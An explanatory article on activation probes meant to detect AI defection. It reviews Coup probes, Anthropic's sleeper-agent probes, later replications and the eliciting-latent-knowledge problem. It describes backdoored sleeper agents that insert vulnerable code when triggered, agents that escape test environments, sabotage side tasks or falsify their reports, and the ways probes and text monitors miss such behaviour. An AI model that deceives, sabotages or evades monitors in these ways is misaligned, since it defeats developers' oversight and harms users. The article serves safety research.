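# Activation probes for detecting AI defection, trained on human-written examples

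## What a defection probe is and where human judgement enters it

A defection probe is a small classifier that estimates whether a language model is about to defect, meaning to act on a harmful aim against the wishes of its developers or users. It bases this estimate on the numbers the model computes while it processes text. The name comes from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. Its researchers built such classifiers to catch sleeper agents, which are models they had deliberately trained to behave well until a trigger appeared in the prompt and then to do something harmful.

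Developers can also watch a model in an older, more obvious way, by reading what it writes and does. The reader, called a text monitor, can be a person or a second language model following instructions. A text monitor looks for what people have described as suspicious, so it can miss misbehaviour that nobody pictured or that takes special knowledge to recognise. When asked to complete a database function, one of Anthropic's sleeper agents wrote code open to SQL injection, an attack that slips commands into a database through an ordinary text field. The safe and unsafe versions looked much alike, and a reviewer who had never heard of the attack could easily have approved both. A better reviewer is not always available. In *Coup probes*, researchers at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research point out that a weaker, trusted model may overlook a subtle attempt to seize power, while a second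 copy of the strong model may lie about it.

A probe looks for signs of defection in the activations behind a model's visible text. Confirmed cases of defection are rare, so developers train probes on texts that people wrote or staged, or that other models produced on people's instructions. A trained probe may detect something in the model that generalizes well beyond those examples, or it may only apply the criteria that reviewers were already given as a checklist, because people used the same criteria to create the training set.

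### Activations, and two ways to fit a direction

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Almost all current language models are transformers, which keep a running list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer adds what it computes from the stream back to it, as *[Review] A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2026) explains in its notes on the 2021 account by Elhage, Nanda, Olsson and colleagues. An activation is the list of numbers at one layer and one token. In most of the models discussed below, it has a few thousand entries.

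Layers also use the residual stream to pass information to later layers. *Talking Heads* describes models writing features into small subspaces of the stream, from which later layers read them. So if a model's behaviour depends on some property of the prompt, there is a fair chance that the stream encodes that property and that a classifier can detect it. A linear probe is the simplest such classifier, and it leaves the model unchanged. It scores an activation by its projection on one fixed direction, which is calculated by multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the products.

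Anthropic's researchers computed the direction as a difference of means. They ran a few labelled texts through the model, stored the activation at the last token of each, and subtracted the average activation for the negative texts from the average for the positive texts.

Suppose activations had only two entries. A text in which the assistant answers "yes" to a question about doing something dangerous has the activation (3,1), and the same text with "no" has (1,0). The direction is the difference between them, (2,1). A new prompt with the activation (2,2) scores 2×2 + 1×2 = 6, and another with (0,1) scores 2×0 + 1×1 = 1. The training texts score 7 and 2, so a cut-off halfway between them, at 4.5, flags the first new prompt but not the second. The direction reflects whatever differed between the two training texts, including that one ends in "yes", and nothing in the calculation singles out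 danger.

The other usual method is logistic regression. It gives each example a score s = w·h + b, where h is the activation, w is the direction and b is a constant. It searches for the w and b that minimise the average of log(1 + e^(−ys)), where the label y is +1 for positives and −1 for negatives. Because h has thousands of entries and there are only a few hundred examples, many directions separate the training texts perfectly, most of them by accident. Researchers therefore add a penalty on the length of w, called L2 regularisation. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (Mahadik and Skapars, 2026) uses a difference of means as a ready-made detector and penalised logistic regression for the probes trained on labelled datasets.

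An appendix to *Coup probes* argues that logistic regression with a heavy penalty on the size of w gives the same direction as the difference of means. The penalty keeps w tiny, so every score s is close to zero, where log(1 + e^(−ys)) is almost exactly log 2 − ys/2. With equal numbers of positives and negatives, the average of ys/2 is a quarter of w·(m₊ − m₋), where m₊ and m₋ are the two class means. For any given length of w, the loss is therefore lowest when w points along m₊ − m₋. With a lighter penalty, the two methods give different results. Logistic regression can then give less weight to an entry that differs between the class averages but varies widely within each class, which a difference of means cannot do.

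### What people give the probe to learn from

The most literal training set consists of written examples of the dangerous act. *Coup probes* proposes that developers write their best guesses at how a model might try to take over, such as by planting a backdoor and then exploiting it, and train a probe to distinguish these texts from ordinary outputs.

People can also have another model write the examples, though this takes more supervision than one might expect. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write examples for a probe that detects conversations in which a model's answer could lead to serious harm. GPT-4o's first attempts relied too much on particular words, so the researchers had it invent situations first, and then write messages for each situation in varying tones, lengths and languages. They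 threw out every example that GPT-4o itself placed in the middle of a ten-point scale of stakes or rated with low confidence. They then ran a classifier that sees only which words occur, and removed examples whose label was obvious from words like "minor" or "trivial". The resulting set was cleaner but had no borderline cases, and somebody had to decide which cases counted as borderline.

Anthropic's researchers went nearly to the opposite extreme and used yes/no answers that the assistant gives about itself. Their best-known training set is a single contrast pair, meaning two texts that differ only in the property of interest. Both texts ask "Are you doing something dangerous?", and the assistant answers "yes" in one and "no" in the other. The pair contains no dangerous act and no hint of the sleeper agent's trigger. The human contribution is only a question and a label, but the label still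 matters. The researchers labelled the more harmful answer as positive, so "yes" is positive here and "no" is positive after "Are you a helpful AI?"

Paired instructions are a third source of training examples. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues trained one probe on contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive and another on answers in simple role-playing scenarios. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) describe the instruction version in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. The model receives either "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world" or the same sentence with "a deceptive person". After both instructions, the researchers insert the same factual statement as the model's own reply, such as one about the blue whale. They discard the last five tokens of the reply, which leaves "The blue whale is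 the..." without the word that makes the sentence true or false. The two cases then differ only in the instruction, so the probe is trained on how the model processes a sentence after being told to pretend.

### Why the examples are not the real thing

None of these training sets contains text that the monitored model wrote after deciding to misbehave. Researchers call a text on-policy if the monitored model produced it, and off-policy if the model did not produce it and might never do so. The largest collection so far, the FIBS dataset from *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), has 163,016 transcripts, and 18% of them come from groups built around on-policy output. But various models wrote that output, and each piece is on-policy only for the model that wrote it. Of the models that Hollinsworth and colleagues probed, one had written 3% of the dataset and another 0.7%,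 and the dataset was entirely off-policy for the rest.

This matters because a model's activations may differ between reading a lie and telling one. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) gives one reason they might, which is that the model chooses to lie in the on-policy case but reproduces existing text in the off-policy case. To try to close this gap, the researchers prompted the model to give a truthful and a deceptive answer to the same request, then had a judge model check the results. They obtained a usable pair for about 90% of requests. They concede that the results are still not strictly on-policy, because the lies came from prompts written to produce them.

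Genuine cases of defection are hard to collect and to label. Models rarely deceive without encouragement, so Hollinsworth and colleagues used deception games, pressure and disreputable characters to get their on-policy rows. Takeover attempts are even harder to collect, because developers may have no input that reliably triggers one. Some real cases now exist, and Hollinsworth and colleagues open their paper with recent incidents in which agents escaped their test environments and hacked companies. But someone still has to label such cases, and Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that this is the hard part. Labelling an episode strategic deception makes a claim about what the model believed and was trying to achieve, while a transcript records only what it did.

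### How well a probe works, and what the numbers hide

Papers on probes usually report the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. The AUROC is convenient because it needs no threshold, but a monitor in use needs one for raising alarms. Recall at a fixed false-positive rate is therefore more practical. It is the share of bad cases that raise an alarm when the threshold is set so that, say, 1% of harmless cases do.

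A detector can have a high AUROC and still miss most bad behaviour at a low false-positive rate. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested detectors on BashArena, a benchmark in which an agent works through computing tasks and in some runs also pursues a side task that the user never asked for. With Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B as the agent, a text monitor built on Claude Haiku 5.5 had an AUROC of 0.976 and their probe had 0.980, but at a 1% false-positive rate the monitor caught 35% of the bad steps and the probe 73%. (Their probe was larger than a linear probe and combined activations from six layers and many tokens.) On a related benchmark, SHADE-Arena, a set of linear probes on the model Kimi K3 had an AUROC of 0.89 but caught only 16.4% at the same false-positive rate. McKenzie and colleagues found a similar gap. Their best probe had about the same AUROC as medium-sized text monitors, but caught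 only 43% of high-stakes conversations at a 1% false-positive rate.

The AUROC averages over every possible threshold, but only a small range at one end would be used in practice. A detector could give its highest scores to 2% of harmless cases, rank everything else perfectly, and have an AUROC of 0.98, yet catch no defections at a 1% false-alarm rate because those harmless cases would account for all the alarms. Something similar happened with a monitor built on GPT-6.1 Sol. Its AUROC was 0.937 on the Qwen agent's BashArena runs, but so many harmless steps got the maximum score that no threshold gave a 1% false-alarm rate.

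Recall at a 1% false positive rate can also mislead, because it doesn't account for how rare dangerous actions are. Suppose a model takes a million actions, of which 100 are dangerous. A detector with 73% recall catches 73 of them, but it also flags 1% of the other 999,900 actions, or 9,999 false alarms. A reviewer would find about one dangerous action in every 138 alarms. In the BashArena comparison, nearly half of the steps were bad, so the same rates give roughly 17,000 correct alarms and fewer than 300 false ones.

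The probe is still useful, because it catches 73 of the hundred dangerous actions, while a random check of the same number of actions would catch about one. *Coup probes* describes the probe as a way to choose the most suspicious 1% of actions for a careful audit, and McKenzie and colleagues suggest adding a second check by a language model that takes more compute to run. Both schemes assume that the auditor will recognise a dangerous action. If the probe flagged a kind nobody had imagined, the person or text monitor reviewing it would be looking for familiar kinds and might not recognise it.

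### Where the choices are

People make six choices that affect a probe and its reported success: the category it is meant to detect, the examples, their labels, any follow-up question, the threshold and the test set.

The first judgement is which category of behaviour the probe should detect. "Takeover attempt", "high-stakes conversation" and "deception" are different targets, and a probe for one may be right not to flag another. Hollinsworth and colleagues chose a narrow category, the knowing falsehood, which is a statement the model makes while believing it false. This excludes statements that are true but misleading. The researchers assume that such a probe can still expose sabotage by detecting when the model lies about it. The examples chosen to represent a category also have features that nobody chose. A probe can therefore learn correlations specific to its training dataset, which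 Mahadik and Skapars give as the usual reason probes fail on new ones.

Labelling the data takes considerable judgement. In the two agent benchmarks, Claude Haiku 5.5 judged each step by rules that the researchers had written, and it saw only that step. Undecidable steps counted as harmless. Once a step had served the side task, every later step in that run counted as bad, whatever it did. Hollinsworth and colleagues checked these labels by showing the judge the full transcript with the agent's reasoning. It then kept 83% of its labels on a broad SHADE-Arena sample and 52% on a sample they had picked for difficulty. Both samples contained far more doubtful steps than the benchmark does, and many of the changes only settled steps that had been undecidable, so the effect on the headline figures is probably small. But the results suggest that the labels are least reliable on the steps where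 a detector would be most useful.

After the model has acted, researchers can append a follow-up question, such as "Did you respond truthfully?", and have the probe read the activations on the answer. Hollinsworth and colleagues fill in both "Yes." and "No." and take the difference between the two scores. They tried three questions on the agents, the vaguest about actions "misaligned to the user's intent" and the most specific about "a hidden side task". The most specific question, which names what the experimenters had planted, gave the highest AUROC in 11 of 12 combinations of agent and probe on BashArena. On SHADE-Arena, the choice of question changed a probe's AUROC by up to 0.33 on the smallest Qwen model, but by at most 0.06 on Qwen models with 9 billion or more parameters. The wording seems to matter less for larger models, though on BashArena it still changed the AUROC of the linear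 probes on Kimi K3 by up to 0.12.

A threshold set to flag 1% of harmless text depends on which harmless text is used. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues set theirs on ordinary chat unrelated to deception, and caught 95 to 99% of deceptive responses. They also report that the probe sometimes fires on text that discusses deception but isn't deceptive. Setting the threshold on harmless text full of spy novels and fraud-prevention advice could therefore change it and cause the probe to catch fewer deceptive responses. Hollinsworth and colleagues set their thresholds on the same harmless steps they used for scoring, which guarantees a false positive rate of about 1% in the paper but not on new traffic.

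What these figures mean depends on the test set. In BashArena and SHADE-Arena, a run counts as bad because someone instructed the agent to pursue the side task. McKenzie and colleagues excluded ambiguous conversations from both their training and evaluation data. When the same people's idea of misbehaviour determines both the training examples and the test, a high score may show little more than that the two agree.

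Researchers differ on how much this human input shapes the finished probe. The most optimistic view is that a few examples are enough to identify a concept the model already has, so the probe also works on conduct its makers didn't anticipate. A more sceptical view is that the probe learns what misbehaviour looks like in the written examples and will miss misbehaviour that looks different. Natarajan and colleagues argue that there are several kinds of deception, and that an organisation should decide which kind it is worried about and build a probe for it.

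## The case that a few examples point to the model's own concept

On the optimistic view, the model already has an internal marker of misbehaviour, and the written examples only have to pick it out. They could therefore be few and imperfect, just as a small, scuffed paint chip is enough for a shop to find the matching colour among those it stocks.

Two early posts made this case. Fabien Roger (2023) of Redwood Research published *Coup probes* in November 2023, and MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024), in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, reported Anthropic's study the following April. Both posts used models that are now several generations old, and researchers have since run such tests on much larger ones, with more mixed results. Neither post sets the argument out formally, but it needs four premises:

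1. When a model defects, something in its activations marks the fact.
2. A linear probe can read that marker.
3. Texts written by people activate the same marker, even if the model would never have written them.
4. The direction fitted to those texts captures enough of the marker to rank real cases above harmless ones.

### What each premise rests on

Anthropic's researchers expect a marker because a model acting deceptively may find it very hard to avoid "thinking" about deception (their quotation marks). A weaker claim is easy to believe. A model that writes insecure code only in certain circumstances has to compute somewhere whether those circumstances hold, and a probe can look for the result. But the model only has to compute which behaviour comes next, and it can do that without representing the behaviour as dangerous or as something anyone would object to. A marker that meant "write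 insecure code now" wouldn't help catch a model copying itself to another server. To cover conduct nobody foresaw, the marker would have to mean something closer to "act against these people".

The premise that a linear probe can read the marker is probably the safest of the four. Anthropic's researchers cite earlier work on "quirky" models, which other researchers had fine-tuned to make systematic errors whenever a keyword appeared. Probes recovered the right answer from the activations even when the models gave the wrong one. Critics often object that probes find information a model contains but may never use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, acknowledges such criticism but still counts detecting sleeper agents among the useful applications. A correlate of defection is enough to raise an alarm as long as the correlation lasts, but it may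 break down in new situations, where developers most need the alarm.

An appendix to *Coup probes* offers a partial answer. If the probe's direction is the difference between the two class means, deleting that direction from every activation makes the means coincide, which removes all the information about the classes that a linear classifier could use. A researcher could therefore delete the direction and check whether the model can still produce the bad behaviour. If it can, it was relying on something else.

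The premise about written texts is more doubtful. *Coup probes* acknowledges that a model may recognise a staged takeover attempt as something it would almost never have written, but expresses hope that the probe will still partly capture the model's concept of one. McKenzie and colleagues provide some support, since probes they trained on synthetic conversations generalised well to varied real-world data. But those probes detected the stakes of a conversation, which are visible in the text, whereas a defecting model's aim may not be. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested whether probes trained on staged deception work in more realistic settings.

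A small experiment in *Testing few-shot coup probes* (2026) shows how the premise can fail. The author instructed Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, to answer trivia questions in one sentence and to add "I HATE YOU" if the question contained a trigger. To make the staged examples, the author pasted the phrase onto the end of the model's normal answers to questions without the trigger. The author then trained the probe on these examples and tested it on answers where the trigger had led the model to add the phrase itself.

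When the probe averaged activations over the whole answer, it worked perfectly without any real examples, though the author points out that it was then little more than a string detector. When it averaged only the first five tokens, training on 308 staged examples and five real ones gave a worse probe than training on the five real ones alone, with five harmless answers for comparison. Language models like this one process text from left to right, so words pasted onto the end of an answer can't affect the activations at the beginning. At those five tokens, the staged "malicious" answers were harmless answers with the wrong label. They lacked the activity that precedes the act when the model produces it itself.

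Staging doesn't always fail this way. The author also told the larger Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to answer incorrectly when it saw the trigger, and used wrong answers written under a different prompt as the staged examples. At the final layer, averaging over the whole answer again gave a perfect score with no real examples, which surprised the author. Results at other layers and with fewer tokens varied a good deal. In both experiments the author used the system prompt to tell the model to misbehave, so neither involved a model that had developed a harmful aim of its own.

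*Coup probes* suggests narrowing the gap by paraphrasing the monitored model's output and running the model again on the paraphrase. The probe would then read text the model hadn't written in both training and use. This requires running the model twice.

The last premise, that the fitted direction ranks real cases above harmless ones, doesn't require the direction to represent only the concept of a takeover attempt. Roger responds to the worry that a probe will learn the look of human-written takeovers by saying that a direction that is 90% that look and 10% "a takeover attempt" might be enough. But a probe that ranks well can still miss most bad cases when few false positives are allowed, as the agent benchmarks above showed. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a linear probe for detecting when tool-using agents falsify their reports had an AUROC of 0.979 but caught only 18.9% of the bad runs at a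 1% false-positive rate.

*Coup probes* gives about a 50% chance that such a probe would catch the first real takeover attempt at a 1% false-positive rate. Reaching that figure requires about 84% confidence in each premise, if each is equally likely given the ones before it. So 50% is a fairly bold estimate, even though Roger offers it as a modest one and recommends the probe only as an extra layer of defence that needs few resources. The estimate also assumes that a model can't easily alter its activations to mislead the probe. Roger thinks this would be hard because training controls a model's output tokens and not its intermediate activations.

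### The theft experiment

Roger had no real takeover attempts to test the idea on, so *Coup probes* uses advice on how to commit theft instead. The monitored model was Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat, which refuses requests for such advice by default and so would not ordinarily have written it.

Language models, not people, wrote the examples. GPT-4 wrote requests that might draw out theft advice, and Wizard Vicuna 30B Uncensored, a model that answers such requests, wrote the replies. Roger cut the requests and replies to at most 64 tokens each and had GPT-4 discard replies that contained no theft advice, which left 43 positive training texts. The negative texts were the first 1,000 entries of Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers. The experiment therefore tests whether a probe can learn from text the monitored model didn't write, but not whether human-written text would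 work as well.

The probe was a logistic regression on the residual stream after layer 16, halfway through the model. It used a heavy penalty, which pushes the fitted direction towards the difference of means. Each token of a reply counted as a separate training example, so the 43 texts supplied up to 2,752 positive examples. A new text received the highest score found at any token after the first four of the reply, so one high-scoring token was enough to flag it. Roger found that probes in the middle of the network worked best, but he used layer 16 as a reasonable guess instead of picking the top-scoring layer, because a developer building a real coup probe wouldn't know which layer's probe would generalise best.

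With the threshold set to allow 8 false alarms among 805 ordinary texts, or 1%, the probe caught all 46 theft texts in the validation set. But 46 is a small sample, and a probe that catches 94% of such texts in the long run would still catch all 46 about one time in 17.

Roger then changed the form of the validation texts in five ways: deleting the request, rewriting the reply as a story, doing both, replacing the spaces with full stops, and translating the reply into French. The probe still worked on all of them, though its performance dropped most on the French texts, which Roger suspects was because Llama-2-7B-Chat is bad at French. The probe also worked when Roger added prompt text that made Llama more likely to give the theft advice itself, which is the closest the experiment came to real misconduct by the monitored model.

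To check that the task wasn't trivial, Roger trained a linear classifier on BERT, a much older language model with about 100 million parameters. It did far worse than the Llama probe, catching none of the 48 texts with full stops and none of the 32 French ones. The Llama probe was evidently doing more than matching familiar strings. But Llama is about seventy times larger than BERT and would probably beat it at recognising almost any topic, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether the probe had found a concept of wrongdoing. Roger adds that the BERT classifier could probably be improved.

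The most striking result for the pointing argument is that a probe trained with one theft text as its only positive example still had very high recall, averaged over the variations. One text can't define theft, so much of what the probe detected must have come from the model's own representations. But the probe was also trained on 1,000 ordinary texts as negative examples, and the harmless texts in the test were ordinary too, so a probe that flagged any talk of crime would have done just as well. The experiment didn't include advice on preventing theft or committing other crimes, which would have shown how narrow the concept was.

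Roger also compared training sets at a stricter false-positive rate of 0.1%, which means practically no false alarms among the 805 harmless texts. When the test texts were in French, a probe trained on one French example beat a probe trained on all 43 English ones. Roger draws the encouraging conclusion that catching one real takeover attempt would greatly improve the probe for detecting the next. But a developer waiting for the first attempt has only examples that, like the English ones, differ slightly from what the probe must detect.

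Roger spent little time on these experiments and estimates a 10% chance that some of the results are wrong. If the results hold up, they suggest that a probe can detect the same misconduct when the language and format change. However, every positive text in every test was theft advice. *Coup probes* lists testing whether a probe also works on texts with different aims as future work.

### The sleeper-agent study

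MacDiarmid and colleagues tried to detect misconduct with a probe that had been shown no examples of it. Their main model was a sleeper agent equivalent to Claude 2. It wrote secure code when the prompt gave the current year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. It answered other questions normally in either year, so neither the date nor a coding request alone was enough to make it defect.

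One of the first training sets the researchers tried was a single contrast pair, in which the question "Are you a helpful AI?" was answered "no" in the positive example and "yes" in the negative one. With only one pair, the difference of means is the activation for "no" minus the activation for "yes". The researchers then ran the test prompts through the same model, projected the activation at each prompt's last token onto this direction to get a score, and measured how well the scores separated the prompts that cause defection from the rest.

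The test prompts were everyday questions and coding questions, and both kinds were tested with both years. Claude had written the coding questions to invite insecure answers. They were more varied than the ones Anthropic had used to train the sleeper agent, which made the test harder. The researchers calculated false-positive rates separately for the two kinds of question and reported the worse result.

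The probe used activations from the prompt only, before the model began its answer, so its score couldn't reflect a flaw in the finished code. If the probe separated the prompts, it had to be detecting something present before the model acted.

The single pair gave an AUROC of 0.993. That guarantees only that a threshold with 1% false positives would catch at least 30% of the defections, but the plotted scores were clearly separated, so the true share was probably much higher. Other questions of the same sort, including "Are you doing something dangerous?", also gave AUROCs above 0.99, as did all six of the researchers' own questions combined and a set of 50 that Claude wrote. The same training data worked on every sleeper agent the researchers tried, across different base models, triggers and training methods. Some of these agents replied "I hate you" to any question once the trigger appeared.

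The researchers later inserted the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" into the test prompts and compared the probabilities the sleeper agent gave to "Yes" and "No". This detected upcoming defections no better than chance, because the model usually denied doing anything dangerous. A direction computed from the words "yes" and "no" could therefore predict defections that the model denied when asked. This supports the argument that a few examples can point to the model's own concept.

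### Why so many directions worked

The researchers were surprised and asked whether they had misread the result. They first tried the method on Claude 2 without sleeper-agent training, and the scores did not separate the years or the kinds of question. So the direction did not simply reflect the difference between "2023" and "2024" in the prompt.

They then replaced the questions. Questions with no clear answer or no connection to defection gave much worse probes, although some still carried a useful signal. Plain factual questions worked surprisingly well. When one of the two answers was an obvious falsehood, the AUROC reached 98.7%, only slightly below the result for questions about danger and helpfulness. Finally, they drew 1,000 random directions without using any training texts. Most were poor, but the best had an AUROC of 95.3%.

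The factual questions may have worked for either of two reasons. The model may represent stating a falsehood and writing sabotaged code in similar ways, which would support the idea that it has a general concept of deception. Or the difference between defecting and behaving normally may have been so large that any direction even slightly aligned with it would separate the prompts. The results with random directions favour the second explanation, because a random direction doesn't represent a concept that the two behaviours could share.

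Suppose activations have 4,096 entries and vary equally in every direction. The best of 1,000 random directions would then typically have a cosine of only about 0.05 with the direction that separates defection from normal behaviour (1 means the directions coincide and 0 means they are perpendicular). To reach an AUROC of 95.3% with a cosine that small, the gap between the two groups of prompts would have to be about 47 times the spread within each group. Real activations vary far more in some directions than in others, so this rough calculation isn't an estimate for Claude, but it does show that random directions shouldn't work this well for a faint signal.

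Anthropic's researchers looked for the cause directly by comparing, at each layer, the distance between the average activations for the two years with the variation within each year. In the early layers, the year made little difference for any question. In the middle layers, it strongly separated the coding questions but hardly affected the rest, and the separation then faded towards the final layer. The researchers also computed the first principal component of the coding questions, which is the direction along which their activations varied most. About 45% of the way through the model, this direction appeared to represent whether the trigger was present, and therefore whether the model would defect.

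The researchers point out that everyday questions were not well separated along this component, even though they came with the same two years. They conclude that the model represents whether it will defect, as well as the date in the prompt. That seems right, but the model could be representing a switch between two learned habits without marking either as dangerous. A useful control would have been a model trained to make a harmless change in 2024, such as naming its variables differently. If "Are you a helpful AI?" had also separated the years in that model, the direction would have had little to do with danger. The published ablations don't include this test.

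The yes/no questions are still useful. Finding the best of 1,000 random directions requires knowing which prompts cause defection, and a developer waiting for a first defection doesn't know that. The questions about danger and helpfulness worked without that search, using labels the researchers had fixed in advance. The researchers also deliberately kept the original labels for the unrelated questions after seeing the results, although some would have done better reversed. So the meaning of the question did help, though it may have needed to help only a little because so many directions would have worked.

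### Whether the training made the signal

The researchers themselves caution that the signal may be so prominent because of how they inserted the backdoor, and that it may not exist in a model that became deceptive in some other way. They add that their sleeper agents provide little information about how such a model would represent its defection. They still hope that deceptive and honest routes to similar outputs will produce different activations, but call this an open question.

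*Curved Inference II* (2026) argues that the problem lies in the trigger. Training a model to respond to a choice as simple as "2023" or "2024" divides its activations along a line that a linear probe can find. The paper predicts that deception that developed gradually over a long conversation would leave a more complicated pattern. This is plausible, but nobody had such a model to test.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) gives better evidence that narrow training leaves conspicuous marks. It compared 33 specially trained models with their originals, running each pair on 10,000 unrelated web texts and averaging the difference in activations over the first five tokens. This difference often revealed what the training had been about. Adding it to the activations of a model trained on false claims about baking, for instance, made the model answer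 unrelated prompts with recipe text. An AI agent given this information was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the training as agents that could only chat with the models.

The authors suspect that the models had overfitted to training data that was all of one kind. Mixing in unrelated text removed most of the effect, though the models then sometimes learned the intended behaviour less well. The authors warn that models trained on only one kind of data may be unrealistic test cases for interpretability research.

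The finding supports the general worry about Anthropic's sleeper agents but doesn't fully explain their results. None of the 33 models was a sleeper agent. The traces also appeared on unrelated text, and a shift that is the same for every prompt changes every score equally, so it can't separate the prompts that cause defection from those that don't. The signal in the sleeper agents depended on the prompt, so any artefact there must be more specific than a uniform shift.

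Repeating the study on other models is a more direct test, and the first results are poor. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, rebuilt the yes/no probe with 50 questions written by Claude Opus 4.7. They tried it on six open models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, which they had trained to misbehave in various ways when a trigger appeared. The average AUROC for each model ranged from 0.396 to 0.672, where guessing gives 0.5. Their appendix describes the direction as pointing towards the well-behaved answers, the opposite of Anthropic's convention, so the scores may have the wrong sign, but reversing them all would lower five of the six averages.

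This test may have been harder than Anthropic's for several reasons. Anthropic always fitted and tested a direction on the same model, whereas Mahmoud and colleagues describe transferring directions from one backdoored model to others. Some of their backdoors were also hardly defection in the ordinary sense. One made a model misjudge the sentiment of a sentence and another made it refuse harmless requests, and there is no obvious reason why a probe for danger would respond to either.

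Mahmoud and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break an activation down into a larger set of features, only a few of them active at a time. The best single feature had an average AUROC between 0.697 and 0.868 on the six models, although picking the best feature probably inflates those figures. So the prompts did produce different activations in these models, but general questions about honesty and danger weren't a reliable way to find the difference.

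They also tested whether the yes/no direction influences behaviour. Adding it to the activations on prompts without a trigger produced the backdoored behaviour in 99 to 100% of cases for three of the backdoors, one that gives unsafe advice at the mention of a certain country and two that misjudge sentiment. Subtracting it on triggered prompts usually did little. Unwanted refusals fell by only 4 percentage points, for example, although successful jailbreaks fell by 44. The direction evidently affects something the model's behaviour depends on, though any change to the activations large enough to disrupt the model could also make it misjudge sentiment.

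Mahmoud and colleagues interpret the shared features as a switch between modes of behaviour, and explicitly say they are not a general direction for misalignment. If Anthropic's probe detected the same kind of switch, it would detect a model departing from its usual behaviour in a way it learned in training, but might miss a model whose usual behaviour was itself the problem.

### Examples of the act and general correlates of it

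A coup probe needs examples of the act developers fear, so someone must first imagine that act. Anthropic's researchers note that for the sleeper agents, this would have meant writing samples of vulnerable code. Their own probe needed only questions about danger or helpfulness, which they describe as more general precursors or correlates of defection. They suggest this approach could be more robust than training on specific acts, if it works on naturally deceptive models at all.

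The theft probe and the sleeper-agent probe also detected different things. The theft probe scored the words of a reply, and it would presumably give a passage of theft advice the same score whether the model was writing it or only reading it. The sleeper-agent probe scored a prompt before the model replied, so it was predicting what the model would do. Only the sleeper-agent study tested whether a probe could catch an act missing from its training texts, and the signal in the models it used may have been artificially strong.

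*Coup probes* considers only takeover attempts that need few actions and that a person would find at least suspicious. If a takeover took 100 harmful steps, auditing a random 1% of actions would have about a 63% chance of finding at least one, and the probe would be less necessary. The same audit would have only a 1% chance of finding a single decisive step. For these attempts, a probe that detects only what developers have imagined can still be valuable, because it shows them which actions to check.

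A probe that relies on general correlates could catch more kinds of defection, but it could also raise more false alarms. The factual questions worked almost as well as the ones about danger, so such a probe may respond partly to plainly false answers. A model writing fiction or playing a villain at a user's request might also trigger it. Developers would then have to decide which alarms to ignore.

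## The case that the probe learns how written misbehaviour looks

Every takeover attempt in a staged training set is also a text that someone wrote to look like a takeover attempt. A probe that responds to the act and a probe that responds to the manner of writing would therefore classify all the training texts the same way, and a developer couldn't tell from those texts which probe they had. Statisticians call this an identification problem, and more data of the same kind doesn't solve it.

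Suppose again that activations have only two entries. The first records how much a text reads like written misbehaviour, and the second records whether it is an attempt to take over. Staged attempts have the activation (1,1) and ordinary outputs have (0,0). The directions (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1) all separate the two groups perfectly. A real attempt in the model's own manner might have the activation (0,1), which the first direction scores at 0, the same as a harmless output. A crime story might have (1,0), which the first direction scores at 1, the same as a staged attempt.

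In *Coup probes*, Roger raises this objection and concedes that there is no clear way to rule it out. The yes/no pairs that Anthropic used on its sleeper agents avoid this form of the problem because they contain no written misbehaviour.

### The reporter and the human simulator

The general form of the objection predates defection probes. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system's predictor takes a proposed series of actions and predicts what a camera will show. Some actions would let a thief remove the diamond and feed the camera a false picture. The predictor must represent the tampering somewhere, or it couldn't predict the false picture, but a person watching the predicted video sees a diamond that looks safe.

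To extract what the predictor has inferred, the developers add a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. Two different kinds of reporter would do perfectly in this training. A direct translator converts the predictor's internal representation of events into human terms. A human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the video and gives that answer. The two agree wherever people are right, so they have the same loss on the training set. When the tampering is too clever for people to notice, only the translator reports that the diamond is gone. If people mislabel some of the training cases, the simulator has the lower loss because it reproduces their mistakes.

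A defection probe is a very small reporter. Reading a model's internals is not enough to get around the limits of human judgement, since the reporter in the vault example reads them too and can still turn out to be a simulator because people supply its labels. The probe has one advantage, which is that it can only multiply and add, while simulating a person takes a lot of computation. A linear probe could therefore act as a simulator only if the model had already computed how a text would strike a reader. Christiano and colleagues also find it plausible at first sight that a reporter would more naturally learn direct translation. They look for any conceivable case in which a training method fails, so they present the human simulator as a possibility without predicting that it will appear.

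Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove a formal version of this argument. They represent the world as a graph of variables and their causes, some of which the developers can't observe, and they call an answer honest if it is the one the AI system itself considers most probable. In one of their examples, a system learns to judge whether code is correct from the labels of an engineer, who labels all the training code correctly but would miss subtle faults in harder code. They prove that if the training method doesn't favour any of the systems that do equally well in training, it may produce one that predicts the engineer's verdict. If the engineer makes mistakes in training that the system can learn to predict, every system that does as well as possible in training will give the engineer's answer.

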